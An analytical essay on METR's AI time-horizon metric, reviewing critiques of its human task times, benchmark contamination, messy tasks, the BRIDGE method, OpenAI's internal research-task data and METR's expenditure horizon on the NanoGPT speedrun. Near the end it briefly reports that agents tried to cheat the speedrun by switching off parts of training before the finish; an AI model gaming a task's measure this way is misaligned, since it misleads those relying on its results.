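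The video and freelance results cast more doubt on substitutes for human time than on human time itself. A person can skip through an hour-long video and answer a question in two minutes, and METR couldn't find data on how long people actually take.

In science, mathematics and software, METR found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. For Tesla's self-driving system, the horizon doubled about every 20 months. Some benchmarks published only one overall score per model, which is not enough to estimate the slope relating human time to AI success, so METR assumed a slope of 0.6. One of these was OSWorld, a set of short tasks on a desktop computer. It is part of the evidence that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than in science, mathematics and software. That figure depends on human time predicting difficulty as well for visual computer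 use as it does for software.

XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It has 108 longer computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim using receipts, bank records and old emails. Annotators estimated how long each would take a skilled person. The paper counts a task as hard for agents if five models averaged less than 30% of the available points, and easy if they averaged more than 70%. Of the tasks estimated to take a person under 30 minutes, 44.4% were hard for agents and 11.1% were easy.

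A step that is easy for a person can be hard for an AI agent. In one booking task, a promotional pop-up keeps moving around the screen. A person closes it without thinking, but the agent works from still screenshots, so the close button has moved by the time it clicks. The researchers conclude that time-horizon trends from software transfer only partially to computer use.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the percentages make it look. All the figures for short tasks are multiples of one ninth, so they may describe as few as nine tasks. The share of hard tasks also rose with human time, from 44.4% in the shortest group to 57.4% in the middle group and 76.3% for tasks over two hours. The models plotted by length completed none of the tasks longer than 163 minutes. An agent with a short time horizon would struggle with many half-hour tasks anyway. The pop-up is better evidence,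 because its difficulty for an agent is unrelated to how long a person takes.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) found a weak link between how long tasks take humans and how hard they are for AI, across a wide range of economically relevant tasks. Their paper, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, draws on thousands of evaluations by workers. Nguyen and Fithian cite this result but add that a single scale of difficulty could still be useful in such cases. Some other property of the tasks might predict which ones are hard, even if human time doesn't.

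The agreement between METR's domains did not persuade Nathan Witkin, a writer who criticizes the method. In a comment quoted by Transformer, he objects that annotators guessed many of the human times, that the other benchmarks are also unrealistic, and that AI companies train heavily for all of them. The benchmarks therefore share sources of error, so their similar trends add less support than they seem to. METR had raised parts of this itself, noting that benchmark tasks are cheap to run and score and so easy to train on, and that people may tend to build benchmarks in areas where progress is about to happen.

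### Errors in the human times

METR's standard analysis treats each human time as exactly known, even when it comes from one person or from an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results without that assumption:

| Change to the analysis | Effect |
|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in human times | Confidence intervals for horizons widen by 14% |
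| Shift human times by as much as individuals typically differ | Horizons move by a factor of 2.3 up or down |
| Take failed human attempts into account | Horizons rise by 28% to 47% |
| Any variation tested | Doubling time moves by less than 10% |

The doubling time is stable because an error that scales every task's human time by the same factor cancels out. If all the human times were too short by a factor of 2.3, correcting them would change horizons of one and two hours to 2.3 and 4.6 hours, and the second would still be twice the first.

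An error that grows with task length doesn't cancel out. One such error would arise if more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, making those tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler could not test whether this had happened. METR argues in its January note that even this kind of error would have little effect on the long-run trend, because task lengths span a factor of about 10,000.

That argument is sound for the whole trend but weaker for recent years. Suppose the longest times are too low by a factor of 2.5 compared with the shortest, and the error grows steadily in between. The whole trend spans a factor of 10,000, or about 13.3 doublings. Correcting the error would add 1.3 more, shortening the doubling time by 9%. The range from one hour to 16 hours spans only four doublings, so correcting the same error across that range would shorten the doubling time by 25%. The METR note credits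 a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with a similar concern. Most of the longer tasks have no measured times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

The choice of people is another source of error. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* (January 2026) called the sample small and biased. METR had recruited people mainly through its employees' professional networks, and had about three successful attempts per task. Witkin also objected that hourly pay rewards slow work, though the essay mentions speed bonuses, which work against this. On a task that takes two hours on average, someone paid $75 an hour would earn an extra $75 by taking an hour longer, but would lose a $150 bonus if somebody else then finished faster.

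METR agrees that a different group of people would produce different times, and that top engineers at AI companies would be faster. It considers consistency more important than the choice of people, because its main aim was to estimate the rate of progress. Witkin's objection therefore weakens a claim like "this model has a five-hour horizon" much more than it weakens an estimate of the doubling time.

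Missing context has a larger effect than any of the corrections in the table. On problems in METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If an agent with a five-hour horizon is comparable to those contractors, its horizon on that code would be only 17 minutes to an hour of a maintainer's time. This is a rough conversion from a small number of problems, and the ratio surely varies between projects. METR warns on its results page that its times probably overstate how long an expert would need.

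Human failures matter even more for estimating when AI will match people. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a horizon based on the point where an AI's success rate falls below that of METR's contractors. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's usual measure over the same period, but I would not rely on the faster figure.

METR's pay scheme lowered the contractors' success rate on long tasks, which makes AI look closer to human level. The point where the human and AI success curves cross is also unstable when the curves are almost parallel, because a small improvement in either one can move it a long way.

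### Few long tasks, and training aimed at them

Only 14 of METR's original tasks had human times between one and four hours, the range that the leading models' horizons passed through during most of 2025. shash42 shows how this affected Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon was 59 minutes even though it passed about 60% of tasks that take one to two hours. The model failed all six tasks that take two to four hours, most of them cybersecurity contests, and those failures lowered the whole curve used to estimate its horizon.

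METR's staff largely accept this criticism. One, who co-wrote the original paper, replied that the limited number and range of tasks was among the main reasons people overrate time horizons. Cotra (2026), who wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* after joining METR, also does not take the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 literally. Other commenters defended the trend, which also rests on six years of earlier results and on similar trends in other data. This evidence supports the long-run rate of progress but can't show whether progress has recently sped up.

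METR had also published descriptions of the tasks, and shash42 argues that a company could raise its models' horizon by training on similar ones. The essay does not accuse any company of doing so deliberately. Companies already train heavily on cybersecurity and machine learning because those skills are valuable, so their models may improve faster on METR's tasks than on other work. Consistent with this concern, the three measures on which the research group Epoch AI found faster progress were mostly about programming and mathematics, where companies have focused their training and a program can check the answers.

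Witkin raises the more specific worry that models have memorised answers. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, METR's main set, have public solutions. Of the 35 task families Witkin could identify in the original study, 11 had public solutions and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell when METR left out the public tasks, which gives some idea of how much memorisation could matter, though the drop may have another cause.

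METR doubts that it can avoid the problem entirely. AI companies can train models on any task that a program can grade, so to avoid overestimating models, METR would have to build tasks more realistic than the ones AI companies train on.

### Messy work and human judgement

METR's tasks are self-contained and scored by a program. Their environments rarely change unless the agent changes them, and few of the tasks penalize a single mistake. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues rated tasks that take a minute or more on 16 such "messiness" factors. The models did worse on the messier tasks.

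None of the models tested in that study passed more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin argues that METR should have made this its main result. The figure doesn't isolate the effect of messiness, because the messier tasks could also be longer. Kwa and colleagues also found that success rates had improved at a similar pace on both halves. Messiness therefore seems to shorten horizons but not stop their growth, at least over the fairly narrow range of messiness in METR's tasks.

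Human graders are stricter than automatic tests. METR reports that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. In one follow-up, project maintainers would not have accepted about half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed the tests. When a time horizon is based on tests, the work counted as finished can therefore include work that a person would still have to repair.

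On 20 November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers did not consider any of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding.

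Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that records from OpenAI and Google also show much shorter horizons on real work than METR's chart implies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, whereas in May METR had measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

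We should expect some gap between the two figures because they come from different models and different tasks, and OpenAI's staff know their own projects far better than METR's contractors know theirs. OpenAI's staff also choose which tasks to give to agents, which could raise or lower the success rate. OpenAI's agents did much better at some types of work than others, succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

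## Rating tasks that nobody has timed

Timing humans on a month-long task would cost far more than the $8,000 Lee calculates for a single attempt. METR averages several successful attempts, and only about half of its contractors' attempts succeed. If people who failed also worked for the full 160 hours, four successes would take about eight attempts and cost $64,000 before bonuses. Twenty such tasks would cost nearly $1.3 million, and AI companies would probably release new models before all the contractors finished.

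When nobody has timed a task, evaluators can estimate how long it would take a person, or infer that time by looking at which AI systems succeed at the task. AI companies can make similar estimates for the real work they give to agents. Evaluators can also ignore hours and compare what people and agents achieve with the same budget.

### METR's November update

METR could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with version 1.1 of its tasks. On 20 November 2026 it added much longer tasks. According to Newsroom America, the human times for these tasks are estimates, so measurements at the top of the scale now depend heavily on how accurate those estimates are.

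*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days. With version 1.1, METR found 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The new figure lies between the two, so it is not evidence that progress has sped up again.

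The result for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is roughly what the trend predicts. In March, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and found a horizon of at least 16 hours. Six months of growth at the new rate would raise that to about 51 hours, compared with 40 in a working week. This is a weak check because The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for the March result. Growth from 8.5 to 40 hours would mean a doubling every 2.7 months, while a start at 55 hours would mean no growth.

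As with version 1.1, an error common to all the longest tasks would change the trend. Suppose the best horizon appears to rise from 4 to 40 hours in a year, which is a doubling every 3.6 months. This is what the result would be if the 40-hour tasks really took a different time:

| True human time of the "40-hour" tasks | True doubling time |
|---|---|
| 20 hours | 5.2 months |
| 40 hours | 3.6 months |
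| 80 hours | 2.8 months |

A shared error of a factor of two is plausible, given METR's earlier finding that about 80% of individual estimates were within a factor of four of the true time.

Estimating hours helps less with tasks that require judgement. One of the new tasks is to design an AI evaluation, which METR's researchers then grade. A person could spend a day or a month on this, and the extra time would not necessarily improve the design. Readers therefore can't tell from an estimate of human time how good the work has to be.

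Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are graded "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Faisal, however, says of the same results that no model clears the bar. The grades suggest progress, but there is no obvious way to convert them into a doubling time. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to verify.

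Tasks like these also take longer to run and grade, which limits how many METR can use. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten working days of access and used five tasks, including one based on a set of rated conceptual arguments. Five tasks can give detailed evidence about a model's strengths and weaknesses, but they are far too few to fit a success curve like the one METR uses to estimate time horizons.

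### Inferring human time from AI results

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, predict how long a task takes people from which AI models can do it. Their method has no connection with Laidlaw and colleagues' BRIDGE games and gridworlds. It uses item response theory to estimate the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together:

log-odds of success = a × (ability − difficulty)

The discrimination, a, describes how sharply a task separates stronger models from weaker ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability is one unit above the task's difficulty has a 73% chance of success. If a is 3, the chance is 95%. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance whatever the value of a.

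Liu and colleagues fitted this formula to results from METR's 170 original tasks and four other benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, the machine learning competitions in MLE-bench, the professional tasks in GDPval and the security challenges in Cybench. Each result had to be a pass or a fail. On METR's tasks, a model passed if it succeeded in at least half of its runs. Liu and colleagues turned each MLE-bench competition into three tasks: making a valid submission, beating the median entry and winning a medal.

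The data covered only 51% of the possible pairs of model and task. A simple success rate would be misleading, because a task that only strong models had attempted would look easier than it is. Estimating model ability and task difficulty together corrects for this.

The difficulties have no natural unit, so the next step is to relate them to METR's human times:

log(human time) = slope × difficulty + intercept

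The fitted line has an R² of 0.81, and each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the human time by 2.26. If a task takes a person 30 minutes, the line predicts almost six hours for a task three units harder. A model has an even chance of completing a task whose difficulty equals its ability, so the line also converts ability into a 50% time horizon. Taking the best model in each two-month period, Liu and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every six months.

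An R² of 0.81 still allows large errors for individual tasks. If METR's human times are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a factor of 10,000, about 80% of the line's predictions would be within a factor of 4.4 of the recorded times. That is about as accurate as METR's estimates without timing. Some of the error comes from inaccuracies in the recorded times, which make the method look worse than it is. But this calculation uses the tasks Liu and colleagues used to fit the line, so predictions for new tasks could be less accurate.

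The very short tasks in SWAA may also account for much of the fit, as they did for the link between human time and AI success in METR's original data. Evaluators most need predictions for the longer tasks.

Liu and colleagues tested their predicted times on tasks outside the calibration, using SWE-bench Verified. Annotators had sorted its tasks into four groups: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and over four hours. They report that the predictions agree well with these labels, but this is a loose test because each of the two middle groups covers a fourfold range. The labels are also rough, as METR found when it timed contractors on four tasks from the shortest group.

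### When AI results define difficulty

A more basic problem is that BRIDGE assumes that whatever is hard for AI takes people a long time. If models kept failing at the moving pop-up in OSWORLD 2.0, for example, BRIDGE would predict a long human time for it, even though it doesn't take people long. Because the predicted times depend on this assumption, evaluators can't use them to test whether human time is a good measure of difficulty for AI.

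A task's predicted human time can also change even though people would still need as long as before. Suppose AI companies train their models heavily on bug reports like those in SWE-bench, and the models start to pass more of these tasks. If a task's estimated difficulty then falls by one unit relative to METR's tasks, its predicted human time falls by 56%.

Liu and colleagues' six-month doubling time is only partly independent validation of METR's trend, although they describe it as independent. They calibrated the scale with METR's tasks and human times, and their theoretical argument for a straight line starts from METR's finding that horizons grow exponentially. With a straight line, any steady rise in ability becomes exponential growth in hours. Their results do add evidence that ability has risen steadily across a wider set of benchmarks.

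The method doesn't work on tasks that no model can do, because a task slightly beyond the best model gives the same results as one far beyond it. Liu and colleagues left such tasks out of their Cybench analysis for this reason. BRIDGE may be useful for estimating missing times for tasks that some current models can do, but it can't rate the month-long tasks that all of them fail.

### Estimated hours for real work

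AI companies have another source of data, the work that their own staff give to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports these success rates for research tasks in November:

| Estimated human work | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI presents both the hours and the success rates as estimates. When a researcher gives a job to an agent, a colleague does not normally do it by hand too, so there is no measured human time to use instead. Real work also rarely comes with a program to score the result.

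A rough time horizon follows from running METR's logistic curve through the two success rates for each month. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of each group on a logarithmic scale gives:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, but the 80% horizon barely changed. In log-odds, agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the curve. The 80% figures are much less reliable because they come from extending a line through two points to tasks far shorter than either group.

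Naam reaches a similar result for 80% success, with a horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for agents' tool errors and for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted.

For comparison, Naam estimates the horizons that the same companies' models would have on METR's tasks. He bases the estimate on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, and a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five extra points. The resulting horizons are about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its internal figure, and about six hours for Google, 41 times its internal figure.

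Familiarity with the code could explain much of the gap. METR's contractors, who were new to its code, took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, this difference alone could reduce the gap from a factor of 33 to between 1.8 and 6.6. The rest could come from messier tasks, stricter judgements of success, or the rule of thumb, which Naam has to extend beyond the models that METR measured.

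#### Which tasks people hand over

The growth in OpenAI's success rates is also hard to interpret. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Suppose a company gave its agents only two kinds of task, monitoring training runs and writing code to serve models, and they succeeded at OpenAI's rates of 79% and 25%, respectively. If monitoring rose from 10% to 40% of the tasks, overall success would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

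Other types of work fall in between. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure between August and October. Changes in delegation could also hide progress, because researchers may give agents harder jobs of the same type and estimated length as the agents improve, which would lower the success rate.

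Success rates also depend on whether tasks completed with human help count. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes an earlier OpenAI report from September, in which more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Counting only unaided successes would have cut that success rate by more than half. The November report describes tasks that agents complete on their own, and Naam notes that OpenAI had updated its method. Combining the two reports' figures into a single trend could therefore mislead.

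### Comparing budgets instead of hours

Time horizons leave out what an agent's work costs. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, enough to pay someone $150 an hour for 16 hours. An agent that can match a person only at a much higher cost may not be worth using.

In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, a measure that includes cost. It is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement on an optimisation problem. The agent is better value up to that budget, after which the person is.

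Calculating it takes two curves, one showing how much an agent improves the result as it spends more, and one showing the same for people. The task needs a continuous score, such as the speed of a program. Nobody has to time people on a complete task, because an estimate of their current rate of progress is enough. Continuous scores also give more information per run than a pass or fail.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors, whose answers implied about 16 hours of work for each 1% speedup. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. At $150 an hour, 16 hours cost $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500,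 and a language model's estimates of the effort behind past improvements gave a similar figure. The human curve is then

speedup in per cent = budget / $2,500

METR started agents from the 78th record, when training took 85.56 seconds, and let them spend about $10,000 per run. It then retested their final programs, because training times vary and a lucky timing can look like an improvement. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. GPT-5.5 achieved a real speedup of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

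The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. A person with $3,300 would be expected to achieve a 1.3% speedup. If the longest horizon was Opus 4.8's, the agent had therefore made most of its 1.5% gain by the time it had spent $3,300, and achieved little with the rest of its budget.

#### Why agents run out of improvements

An agent that beats a person with a budget of $1,000 won't necessarily beat a person with $10,000 if it is run ten times. METR explains this by comparing optimisation to picking apples. An agent quickly picks the low apples but can't reach the higher ones, so a second run finds little that the first one missed. People pick more slowly but can reach more of the tree.

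The horizon therefore depends on which record the agent starts from. A recent record may already include improvements found by agents, which leaves fewer for the next agent to find and shortens its horizon. If the record is old, the model may have seen later solutions in its training data, which lengthens its horizon. A company could also have trained its model on the speedrun itself, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said whether it did.

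The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimated cost of human progress. Suppose an agent achieves a 1.5% speedup with its first $2,000 and nothing after that. If human progress is estimated to cost $2,500 per 1%, the agent's expenditure horizon is $3,750. If the true cost is $5,000 per 1%, the horizon doubles to $7,500, although the agent's work is the same. METR argues that errors in this estimate should affect comparisons between models less than they affect the dollar figures.

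In the first version of this example, the agent does $3,750 worth of human work for $2,000, so using it saves $1,750. METR calls this the cost saving and considers it a somewhat better guide to an agent's economic value, though harder to estimate.

The NanoGPT comparison counts different costs for agents and humans. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs, whereas the $2,500 covers only human labour. METR acknowledges that its agents probably ran experiments inefficiently, but judges from the curves that cheaper runs would not change the horizons dramatically.

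Even the longest horizon is small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human effort that The Decoder reports for the contest. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the better agents' changes good enough to include, but described most as adjustments to existing settings. The agents also tried to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

These results are weak evidence about the newest models, since the strongest ones tested were GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. METR has kept using the contest, and included a version with a restricted budget among its five tasks for Opus 5.5 in September. The results also cover only agents working alone. A researcher who knows when to use an agent might do better than either could alone, though METR notes that people have sometimes done worse with AI than without it.

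The method suits problems with a single clear score, steady past progress and cheap tests. Much research has none of these. Designing a useful evaluation, for example, has no agreed score that an agent could improve by 1%. Even for problems that do fit, the expenditure horizon will stop working if agents' returns no longer diminish faster than people's, because the two curves may then never cross. In that case, METR suggests comparing what an agent and a person each spend per 1% improvement.
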